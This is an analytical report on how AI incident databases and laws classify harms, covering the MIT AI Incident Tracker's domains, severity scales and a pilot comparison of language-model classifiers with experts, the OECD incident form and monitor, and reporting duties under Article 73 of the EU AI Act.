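| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use | 7% | 42 (3%) |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | Competitive dynamics | 19% | 24 (2%) |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness | 26% | 314 (21%) |

Sidhu and colleagues group these domains with the taxonomies that classify harm. Simon Mylius, who created the tracker's classification tool, instead describes them as types of risk in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), and points out that they have no category for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property. His description fits better, because "malicious actors" identifies who caused the trouble, "privacy" is an interest, and "lack of capability" is a technical cause. Domain 7 contains a 2018 incident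 that harmed warehouse workers and another from that year that harmed the passengers and crew of an aeroplane. Only the severity scores distinguish them, with direct physical harm scored 2 for the warehouse incident and 4 for the aeroplane incident.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a taxonomy of risks can work for incidents at all. Domain 6, for example, holds 19% of the risks but fewer than 2% of the incidents, probably because many of its subdomains describe conditions rather than events. Companies that rush to release unsafe systems are an example of "competitive dynamics", but a journalist is more likely to report the accident that follows, which the tracker would then list under another domain. A low count in domain 6 is therefore poor evidence that the risk is small.

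The single label for the tax-office case is easy to choose because the definition of the fraud subdomain includes "impersonating a trusted or fake individual for illegitimate financial benefit". The privacy subdomain fits badly because it covers AI systems that leak or infer personal data, and these victims gave theirs to a caller. The label identifies the fraudsters' method and the scores record the harms, so nobody has to decide whether the money or the trust mattered more.

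The rule of one domain per incident can still mislead people who look for trends in the data. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) used the tracker's labels to report that AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022. But the subdomain for false information covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. A scammer's deepfake is deliberate, so it belongs in domain 4, which covers malicious actors. AI-generated falsehoods could therefore have risen sharply overall despite the reported fall. *RiskNet* uses the same seven domains but allows several per incident, so its coders could enter the deepfake under both misinformation and malicious actors.

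### From news reports to scores

Mylius wrote in April 2025 that the pipeline called a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model read all the reports, summarised the incident and listed the reported harms. It also chose the domain, the subdomain and three causal labels: whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. In the second call, the model rated the severity of each harm. It received only the structured list from the first call, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The model also wrote a short justification for every decision and rated how well the reports supported a reliable classification.

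Software can also apply a new scale to old incidents, which is an advantage over human coders. AI Incident Tracker (2025), a June update note, announced that severity scores would run from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, and that the pipeline had already reclassified every earlier incident. The FBI, by contrast, could never convert its old summary totals to the fuller format, because no record remained of the discarded offences.

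The tracker's figures for past years can change without any new information about those years. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an older page that covered roughly 1,200 incidents, 35% fell into the "high risk" tier of the EU AI Act. In the initiative's current overview, the share is 26%. Both percentages correspond to a little over 400 incidents, although the database grew by about a third in between. Most likely a revised pipeline moved some of the old incidents to another tier. Different versions also circulate at the same time. The AI Incident Database's page for the *MIT* taxonomy shows labels for only 988 incidents and an earlier list of 23 subdomains. Anyone who quotes a figure from the tracker should give the date of the data.

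### Thirteen types of harm, five levels

The severity scale began with ten types of harm based on CSET's categories. Five are material: injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to privacy, to people's rights or to democracy. The June 2026 data still had these ten. Since then, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker has added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Psychological harm was one of the types that CSET dropped from its second edition. Epistemic harm, roughly harm to people's ability to know what is true, is probably the closest of the thirteen to the loss of trust in the tax office, though people can also distrust an institution when they have no trouble recognising its calls.

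Each type has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT FutureTech, the research group with which Mylius is affiliated, used a closely related scale in a survey of experts. Three of its ten columns show what the levels mean:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | None, or under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
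| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state |

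A rating of 3 for physical harm can mean that 50 people died, while a 3 for privacy can mean that a company exposed the names and email addresses of 5,000 customers. Few people would call these equally bad, and Mylius states that the levels are comparable only within one type of harm. Yet the tracker's website has a ready-made chart of incidents by their highest rating in any category. This compares levels across types of harm, so a leak of two million people's data would rank above a crash that killed 50.

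Even within one type of harm, the scores only rank incidents by severity. For physical harm, the step from 2 to 3 separates injury from death, while level 4 alone ranges from about a hundred deaths to a million. An average of such scores has no clear meaning, so *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses the number of incidents at each level instead.

The survey's thresholds also allow a rough check on the model's scores. The model gave ten incidents in the June 2026 data a 5 for direct financial loss. If the tracker used the survey's thresholds, each of them would have cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker's threshold for money is much lower or the model sometimes scores losses too high.

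A severity score also depends on what counts as one incident. Suppose each of the 200 taxpayers lost $2,000. Counted as one incident, the campaign cost $400,000 and scores 2 for financial loss. If editors entered it once per victim, the database would have 200 incidents that each scored 1. The same problem arises on a larger scale with harms that no single event causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that a scale for individual incidents leaves out diffuse harms such as worker displacement. Mylius told Booth that disinformation and the erosion of rights and privacy are less obvious in any one incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

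### Overlapping counts and multiple serious harms

The domain counts in the first table add up to 1,498, the number of incidents in the data, but the harm counts do not, because one incident can score high on several types of harm. An analyst who adds the incidents that scored 3 or more for financial harm to those that scored 3 or more for privacy harm will count some incidents twice.

Level 1 needs more care because it covers both small harms and no harm. An incident in which a pensioner loses $8,000 gets the same financial score as one in which nobody loses money. Counting only incidents at level 2 or above excludes those without financial harm, but also excludes small losses like the pensioner's.

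Profiles are most useful for finding incidents that caused several kinds of serious harm. On the tracker's website, users can set a separate threshold for each type of harm and combine the filters, for example to list every incident with a score of at least 3 for both money and privacy.

An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, was devoted to incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories. Its figures go up to 2024 and are now out of date. It reported that the number of these incidents had risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, and that malicious actors accounted for a growing share of them. The yearly totals are raw counts, and the whole database was growing fast in those years, so they don't show that the typical AI incident harmed more interests over time.

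Counts made with the new scale could not simply continue that series. A sexual deepfake of a child might once have scored high only for malicious content. With the three additional types, it could also score high for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation. The longer list of harms would therefore increase the number of incidents with several serious harms.

The June 2026 data also score each type of harm three times, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the reports, which makes 30 scores per incident. In the tax-office case, the stolen money would be direct harm and a refund that someone later missed would be indirect. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* measures how far the scores for each type lean towards the top of the scale. Malicious content ranks first for direct harm, but financial loss ranks first for inferred harm. Much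 of the financial harm in the tracker may therefore have been inferred by the model rather than reported by journalists.

The same paper includes a badly misleading summary of the profiles. It ranks the types of harm by an index of how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels, and suggests that the types at the top may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. Environmental damage comes first, with an index of 0.461, but the formula would give 0.462 if every incident had the same environmental scores. The category ranks first because almost every incident scored negligible or lower in it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, another older page, reports that only one incident had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The paper warns that a high index does not mean greater severity, which leaves little reason to use the index for setting priorities.

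### Comparing the models with two experts

The tracker's reliability depends on the accuracy of the model's labels. In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating might differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, on the 0 to 10 scale used at the time. These differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantified ones.

The first structured comparison is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a pilot study of ten incidents. The researchers took one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and independently classified each incident, following the same instructions that the models receive. They used five taxonomies: harm severity, the risk levels of the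 EU AI Act, the causal labels, the domain and the subdomain. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for every item. The researchers compared eight language models with these consensus labels. Four were versions of Claude (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5), and the others were Kimi K2.5, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT 5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

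For domains, subdomains and causal labels, the researchers measured exact matches, the share of items on which two raters chose the same category. That is too crude for severity, where a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. For the two taxonomies with ordered levels they therefore also calculated quadratic weighted kappa:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

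*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater put at level *i* and the second rater put at level *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if each rater had assigned levels at random, in the same proportions as in their actual ratings. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the square of the distance between the levels, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The result is on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

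Suppose two reviewers each give 100 scores, 90 of them 1s and ten of them 3s. They agree on 84 of the 1s and four of the 3s, and in the other 12 cases one chose 1 and the other chose 3. The exact match is 88%, but the weighted kappa is only 0.33. If the second reviewer had chosen 2 in those 12 cases, the exact match would still be 88%, but the weighted kappa would rise to 0.80.

The two experts' ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk levels, which are "fair" and "moderate" agreement on the conventional scale the researchers cite. The experts thus often differed about how severe a harm was, even though they had the same reports and instructions. Some of the disagreement was due to incomplete reports, and the researchers also mention the experts' different levels of experience.

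Several models matched or exceeded this human baseline on harm severity, domain and causal labels without any change to their instructions. On exact matches, every model was well above the baseline for causal labels. For domains, most were close to it and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above. For subdomains, the models that fell short were about ten percentage points below, a difference of one incident. The models did much worse on EU risk levels, where four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than random labels would have.

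The researchers then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning about the EU levels and propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

They also ran each model three times on every incident to see how often it gave the same answer. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Consistency doesn't guarantee quality, since a model that gave every harm a 1 would score 100%. Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that beat the baseline for harm severity most clearly. But at 69% consistency, many of its labels would change if someone ran the pipeline again.

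### What ten incidents can show

The sample is large enough to reveal a gross failure, such as the negative kappas for the EU levels, but too small to rank models with close scores. The researchers treat differences of one or two incidents as noise. If a model matches the consensus on seven incidents out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. The figure for harm severity rests on 100 ratings, ten for each incident, but these provide less evidence than 100 independent ratings would, because a reviewer who misreads one vague article may get several of its ten scores wrong.

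The sample also overrepresents the socioeconomic and environmental domain, which accounts for one in ten sampled incidents but fewer than 2% of those in the tracker. Covering every domain makes sense when looking for weak spots, but the results don't measure the tracker's overall accuracy.

The comparison with the human baseline also favours the models. The baseline is how often the two reviewers agreed with each other before their discussion, whereas the models only had to agree with the consensus reached afterwards. If the reviewers chose the same domain for six of ten incidents and each gave way on two of the other four, each reviewer would match the consensus on eight incidents, but a model would need to match it on only six to meet the human baseline. The tracker's website now states that its agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two experts. Even if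 that is true, the models may not do as well as an expert.

Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their own study. They compared a model's agreement with individual humans to the agreement between pairs of humans. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between model and human and 0.56 between humans. They had only three to six human pairs per topic, and they call the result a sanity check rather than a test of equivalence.

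The finding that the revised instructions worked is the least certain, because the researchers wrote and tested them on the same ten incidents. The clarifications may suit those incidents better than others. The researchers plan to run a larger study and set aside some human-reviewed incidents for testing.

### Scoring the relevance of every domain

In the pilot, reviewers and models had to choose one category in each taxonomy, except when scoring severity. The researchers suggest that a future version could instead score the relevance of every category. A model would then rate all seven domains for each incident, which would be more informative when several apply.

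In an invented example for the tax-office case, a model might score malicious actors at 0.9, privacy at 0.4, misinformation at 0.3 and the other domains at 0. Dividing each score by their sum of 1.6 would give shares of about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.19. A hundred such incidents would then add about 56 to malicious actors, 25 to privacy and 19 to misinformation, keeping the total at 100. Anyone who needs a single label could use the domain with the highest score.

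Relevance scores would also reduce the disagreement that arises when reviewers must choose a single label. Two reviewers who think the malicious actors and privacy categories fit an incident almost equally well would give similar scores, even if they would have chosen different labels.

The tracker would still need its severity scores, because relevance does not measure how much harm an incident caused. If a bank employee stops a voice-cloning scam in time, for example, the malicious actors category is fully relevant but the financial loss is zero.

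The models might also score relevance badly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that language models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. If a model scored every domain between 0.4 and 0.6, each would get roughly a seventh of the incident, and the result would be less informative than a single label. Checking for this would take far more human work, because a reviewer would have to score seven domains and 24 subdomains for every incident. Those scores would be graded judgements like the severity ratings, on which agreement between the two experts was only 0.31.

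## The OECD reporting form and incident monitor

CSET and the MIT tracker classify incidents that others have already reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has designed a form for the people who report them. It also runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. Both use the definition of an AI incident that the OECD published in 2024.

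### A definition with four groups of harm

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to "any of the following harms":

- (a) injury or other harm to people's health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
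- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

They based this partly on the draft EU AI Act, which had a similar list for serious incidents.

The words "any of" mean that an event counts as an incident if at least one group on the list applies. An event to which all four apply is still a single incident, and nobody has to decide which harm was the main one.

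The four groups work less well as categories. Perset and Aranda put financial loss under (d), as harm to property, along with damage to an organisation's reputation. In the tax-office case, the stolen money and the lost trust would both fall under (d), and the exposed data under (c). A record listing only (c) and (d) would not show whether the tax office had lost any trust. Some placements also vary by country. Harm to an election falls under (b) in countries that count elections as critical infrastructure, and under (d), as harm to communities, elsewhere.

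Near misses are not incidents under this definition. The OECD calls them hazards, a category for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

An annex to the paper gives a more detailed list of seven types of harm and states that one incident may cause several of them. It classifies damage to public trust in an organisation as reputational harm, and damage to the political system or the rule of law as harm to the public interest. The OECD later used these seven types on its reporting form.

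### From 88 criteria to 29

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 criteria, or possible fields, from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, framework for classifying AI systems and product recalls portal. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country and the affected groups, then added 19 to cover important details the ten had missed. The group of criteria on the details of the harm lost the most, falling from 17 to 4.

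Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the AI system's connection to the incident, the severity and the type of harm. The rest are optional to keep reporting quick, but a country that adopts the form can require more.

Harm type is criterion 11. Submitters can select any number of these options:

- physical
- psychological
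- human or fundamental rights
- reputational
- economic/property
- public interest/critical infrastructure
- environmental
- "other", with a space for details

This is multi-label classification, and the form has no field for a primary harm. It also lacks some fields proposed in the 2024 paper, including whether a harm is reversible and how long it lasts. Those would have been useful for the tax office, since distrust that fades in a week is a much smaller problem than distrust that lasts for years.

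### The tax-office case on the form

Suppose each of the 200 victims lost $2,000, and an employee of the tax office reports the incident. The table shows how she might fill in the main fields. Perset and colleagues list the kinds of quantity a submitter can select but don't specify where to enter the amounts, so the example assumes a box beside each kind.

| Field | Possible entry | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
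| Connection to the AI system | Overreliance and intentional misuse | Yes |
| Severity | Incident | Yes |
| Harm type | Economic/property; human or fundamental rights; reputational | Yes |
| Quantification of harm | Economic losses: $400,000; affected stakeholders: 200 | No |
| Affected stakeholders | General public; government | No |
| Adverse impacts on rights | "Fraudsters obtained account data" | No |
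| Associated AI principles | Privacy; digital security | No |
| Critical functions | Government operations and public administration | No |

These entries show that someone misused an AI system, that the losses came to $400,000, and that the incident also harmed a right and someone's reputation. The optional fields show that the right was privacy. If the employee had skipped them, the selected options would show only harm to "human or fundamental rights".

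Because submitters can enter a rights violation in two places, counts of such violations depend on which field an analyst uses. Suppose submitters file 100 reports of privacy violations, selecting rights as a harm type in 70, filling in the separate rights field in 50, and doing both in 40. Using either field alone would miss some cases, and adding the two totals would give 120. The correct method is to count reports with an entry in either field, which gives 80. The other 20 violations would appear only in the descriptions. A coding rule would help, such as the one *Whose Risks Count?* uses to apply the OECD's harm types to company disclosures. Under that rule, a privacy violation always counts as harm to rights, and as economic harm only if the text names a loss or describes an attack on systems or data.

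The severity field applies to the whole incident. It has five levels, from "hazard" to "disaster", and submitters may select more than one. But if the employee selected both "incident" and "serious incident", a reader could not tell whether the serious harm was to the money, the data or the trust. The MIT tracker scores each type of harm separately, which avoids this problem.

The quantities have the same problem. The 200 affected people lost both money and data, but the distrust affected many more. If 50,000 taxpayers stopped answering the office's calls, the employee could reasonably enter either 200 or 50,000 as the number affected. Neither figure would be linked to a specific harm, so someone who read "50,000" next to "$400,000" might conclude that each victim had lost $8.

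Institutional trust has no option of its own. "Reputational" is the best fit under the 2024 paper, but a reader might take it to mean harm to the official whose voice the fraudsters cloned. A colleague could choose "public interest/critical infrastructure" instead, because collecting taxes is a government function, or write "loss of trust" under "other". To find every incident that damaged trust in an institution, a researcher would have to search all three options and then read the descriptions.

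The description can contain everything the other fields leave out, so someone studying this one case might lose nothing. The omissions matter more when a researcher wants to count or compare thousands of reports. The OECD could fix most of them by repeating the severity and quantity fields for each harm selected. The tax-office employee would then make three severity ratings instead of one, and some people might give up before finishing the form.

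Little evidence exists yet on how people would use the form. The OECD planned to test it by letting anyone submit reports to its monitor, but was still developing the open submission process in early December 2026.

### How the monitor assigns harms

For now, the monitor relies on news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that begins with Event Registry, a news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event", and the OECD retrieves the events that involve AI.

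Two OpenAI models then sort the events. GPT-4o mini removes those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o classifies each of the others as an incident, a hazard or neither. The models repeat this for the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. If GPT-4o first labels an event an incident but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.

A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets, chosen by how popular each outlet is in its own country. It writes a summary and fills in fields such as harm types and affected groups. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

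The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can list several harm types for one event. In June 2026, its entry on deepfakes of the Brazilian actress Paolla Oliveira listed psychological, reputational and rights harms. Its entry on a 13-year-old Canadian girl who died after social media algorithms repeatedly showed her material about suicide listed death and psychological harm. Both entries had the severity label "AI incident", so the label did not distinguish a death from damage to a reputation.

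Until November 2024, the monitor used an older method that, according to the OECD's archived note *Event Registry data*, allowed only one harm type per event but several affected groups. The software used only three sentences of an article, and its harm type matched the human-made label for about 57% of the test incidents. Some of the mismatches may have been real harms that the label left out, which can happen whenever an incident has several harms but the label records only one. The OECD is now reclassifying the older events with the new method. Until it finishes, a rise in secondary harms after 2024 could be due to the change of method alone.

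The current method still works badly for harms that develop slowly. The software collects articles for four days after an event and assigns harm types when it adds the event to the monitor. In the tax-office case, the first reports would probably be about stolen money and data. If journalists discovered two months later that taxpayers were ignoring genuine calls, the monitor would probably treat their articles as a separate event. One entry would then list financial and privacy harms, another would list damage to trust, and none would list all three. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that databases built from news over-represent dramatic events and under-represent gradual ones.

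When articles do mention trust, the harm types record it inconsistently. An OECD entry from November 2026 describes people who used smart glasses to cheat in South Korean language exams. The model's explanation mentions damage to trust in public testing, and the entry lists public interest, rights and reputational harms. In the June entry on people who used AI-generated photographs to cheat in Turkish driving tests, the explanation mentions the integrity of the licensing process, but the entry lists public interest and rights harms and no reputational harm. The two schemes may have differed in some relevant way, but the harm types alone don't show which entry involved a loss of trust.

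Harm types on the monitor can also refer to harm that has not happened. Another November entry, about a German regulator's warning of a future cyberattack on banks, lists economic and public interest harms. Anyone counting actual harms has to exclude such hazards. This was easier in June, when each entry had a severity line with "AI incident" or "AI hazard", but the November entries have no such line, so a reader has to look for the status in the model's explanation.

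The model also makes obvious errors. In June it classified a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot drowning swimmers as a hazard, partly because the system could plausibly prevent harm. By November, its explanations mentioned a category called "Beneficial Use", which the OECD may have added to catch such cases. The methodology page gives no accuracy figures for the new harm types. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a method for assessing AI risks, criticises the monitor's automated approach for recording affected groups inconsistently, especially when the harm is complex.

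The monitor's totals also lack a consistent unit of count. One November entry covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, while the entry on Oliveira concerns one woman. The methodology page puts new incidents and hazards at about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Between 29 June and 27 November 2026, the total rose from about 16,133 to 19,438, or roughly 22 a day.

### Fourteen themes in the news

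The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also groups the monitor's media reports by theme into 14 clusters and examines whether each cluster's share of the coverage is increasing, declining or intermittent. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

Unlike the harm types on the form, these themes mix technologies, victims and interests. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl fits the themes of synthetic media, child safety and privacy, while its harm types might be psychological harm and harm to rights. The themes are useful for following what journalists write about, but they can't replace a record of who was harmed and how.

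The OECD's summary of the analysis does not make clear whether an event can belong to more than one cluster, which affects how to read the trends. If each event belongs to only one cluster, the share for child safety would fall when analysts put more sexual deepfakes of children under synthetic media, even if just as many children were harmed. If clusters can overlap, both shares could rise together.

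Under either rule, a falling share doesn't mean a problem is shrinking. If privacy accounted for 100 of 1,000 events one year and 150 of 2,000 the next, its share would fall from 10% to 7.5% while the number of privacy events rose by half.

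## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

On the OECD's form, the choice of harm type affects only what people can later find and count. Under the EU's AI Act, the type of harm also determines whether a company must report an incident and how soon.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes. The table lists these outcomes with their interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

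| Limb | Outcome in the Act | The draft's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Health | A person's death or serious harm to a person's health | Includes an illness that requires a hospital stay, or a serious psychological disease |
| (b) Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct |
| (c) Rights | Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale |
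| (d) Property and environment | Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that stops the owner using it as intended and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |

The Act's list of outcomes closely resembles the OECD's definition, and again one outcome is enough for an incident to qualify. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes the outcomes as alternative conditions in its questions.

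The reporting duty in Article 73 is much narrower than the definition. It applies only to providers of high-risk systems. Providers are roughly the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A general voice-cloning program is not on the list, so its maker would not have to report the tax-office case under Article 73, however many interests the calls harmed. The limbs of the definition would also fit that case badly, because the draft discusses property mainly as things that someone can damage and repair, which hardly describes stolen savings, and no limb covers trust in an institution.

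The rights limb is the most open to dispute because it alone lacks the word "serious". The Commission argues for a narrow reading because the reporting duty covers only serious incidents, and because authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. The second reason is practical and fairly persuasive, but the first is close to circular, since "serious incident" is the term that Article 3(49) defines. The legislators could also have written "serious" into this limb, as the OECD did soon afterwards for rights violations in its definition of a serious AI incident. The draft also includes an example in which a credit-scoring system wrongly marks one person as unreliable, and that person is then refused a loan. The example illustrates indirect causation, but it is hard to see how it would meet the large-scale requirement.

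*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified uniform assessment of the "serious" threshold as a key difficulty. This is a problem of inter-rater agreement in which the raters are companies with an incentive to conclude that an incident need not be reported.

### The deadlines

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, gives these outer limits, counted from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer learns of the incident:

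- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests and involves at least three member states. The draft guidance requires a report only if the infringement is also a serious incident. This reading is probably right, because the two-day rule refers back to the general duty to report, which covers only serious incidents.

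These deadlines don't rank the harms by severity, since a company has five times as long to report a death as a destroyed power station. EU medical device law uses the same three periods and sets two days for a serious threat to public health. The shortest period is probably meant for harm that may still be spreading, which a quick response can limit.

### A death and discrimination in one hospital

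Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. After an update, the system ranks patients who need an interpreter below equally ill patients who don't. A woman with sepsis waits seven hours and dies, and a review finds the same error in 400 other cases. Assume for now that the software is not legally a medical device and that its maker has no other reporting duties.

The incident meets the health criterion if the patient who died would probably have survived without the error. This holds even though a doctor relied on the ranking, because the draft guidance counts indirect causes and gives a very similar example. The incident also arguably meets the rights criterion, because language is a close proxy for ethnic origin, EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in healthcare, and 400 patients plausibly counts as large scale.

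When an incident involves both discrimination and a death, the 10-day deadline applies. Discrimination alone would have a 15-day deadline under paragraph 2, but the rule on deaths begins "Notwithstanding paragraph 2" and therefore overrides it.

The answer is less certain if the maker sold the system to hospitals in five countries and the update had the same effect in all of them. The discrimination could then be a widespread infringement, which has a two-day deadline. Both special deadlines override the 15-day limit, but neither the Act nor the draft guidance has a rule for choosing between them. The better reading is that the maker has two days, because a report within that time also meets the ten-day deadline. German judges treat overlapping offences similarly, taking the penalty from the most severe statute while still naming the others.

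Article 73 requires a report of the incident, not of each harm, so it does not call for a maker to report the discrimination after two days and the death separately after ten. It also allows the first report to be incomplete, which helps because nobody is likely to analyse hundreds of rankings in two days.

It is also unclear when the reporting period starts. Suppose the hospital discovers the error on Monday and the maker hears about it on Friday. The words "where applicable" could mean that the period starts on Monday because the hospital, as the deployer, knows of the error, or that the hospital's knowledge counts only when the hospital itself has to report. The second reading seems fairer to the maker, and it fits the draft's rule that a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider. Under the draft, the hospital would have 24 hours to inform the maker.

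### When another law already requires a report

Article 73 has two exceptions to avoid duplicate reports. Under paragraph 10, if the AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the provider must report only infringements of fundamental rights. Paragraph 9 sets the same limit for providers of systems for the Act's listed high-risk uses if other EU law already gives them equivalent reporting duties.

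Triage software may well be a medical device. If so, the maker would report the woman's death under the Medical Device Regulation, and only the discrimination under the AI Act. The deadline for the AI Act report is unclear. It could be ten days, because a person has died, or 15, because the maker would not have to report the death under that Act. Fifteen days seems the better reading, but a cautious maker would report within ten. The draft guidance does not resolve the question, because it has only a bracketed ellipsis in place of an example for medical devices.

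For paragraph 9, the draft treats several EU laws on cybersecurity and resilience as equivalent. These include the NIS2 Directive, which covers operators of important services, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and systematically chooses low-income areas. The company would report the blackout under the other laws and the discrimination under the AI Act.

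This interpretation creates a problem for the infrastructure part of the definition. In one passage, the Commission explains when an incident reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act. In another, it concludes that incidents involving AI systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water, must be reported under the AI Act only if they violate fundamental rights. If the second passage is correct, the two-day reporting deadline for infrastructure incidents would rarely apply to the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure.

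The exception in paragraph 9 could also leave some harms unreported. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services of a network or information system. If a water company's AI system works as designed but makes a bad decision that injures someone, NIS2 might not require a report. The AI Act would not require one either if the exception covered every harm except those to fundamental rights. The word "equivalent" in paragraph 9 could prevent this gap, but only if regulators compare which harms the two laws cover, rather than just checking that both require reports.

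The exceptions would also distort any statistics based on AI Act notifications. Deaths involving medical AI would mostly be reported to the medical device authorities, while discrimination by the same products would be counted in the AI Act's figures. Someone who used only those figures might conclude that medical AI threatens equality far more than health.

### Four reports about one update

Now suppose the software is a medical device and the same update left patient records open to the internet. A stranger copied 30,000 of them, and the hospital shut down its computers for two days. Data protection and cybersecurity law would also apply.

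| Law | Reason for the report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Copied records | Hospital, to the data protection authority | 72 hours |
| NIS2 Directive | Severe disruption of services | Hospital, to the national incident response team or other competent authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
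| Medical Device Regulation | Death | Maker, to the medical device authority | 10 days |
| AI Act | Discrimination | Maker, to the authority that the member state has chosen for this purpose | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

The hospital would probably also have to tell the patients that their records were copied, since the GDPR requires this when a breach puts people's rights at high risk. If the software were not a medical device, its maker might have to report the security failure under the Cyber Resilience Act, with a first warning within 24 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, this reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026.

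So each authority receives the part of the event that concerns it, and may receive nothing about the rest. The Commission acknowledged in its draft that AI Act reports may overlap with those under the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, and promised to explain later how they relate.

The AI Act requires authorities to share some information about incidents. When a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, receives a report about fundamental rights, it must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident.

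### When the duty begins

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have published a final version, so the interpretations above are provisional.

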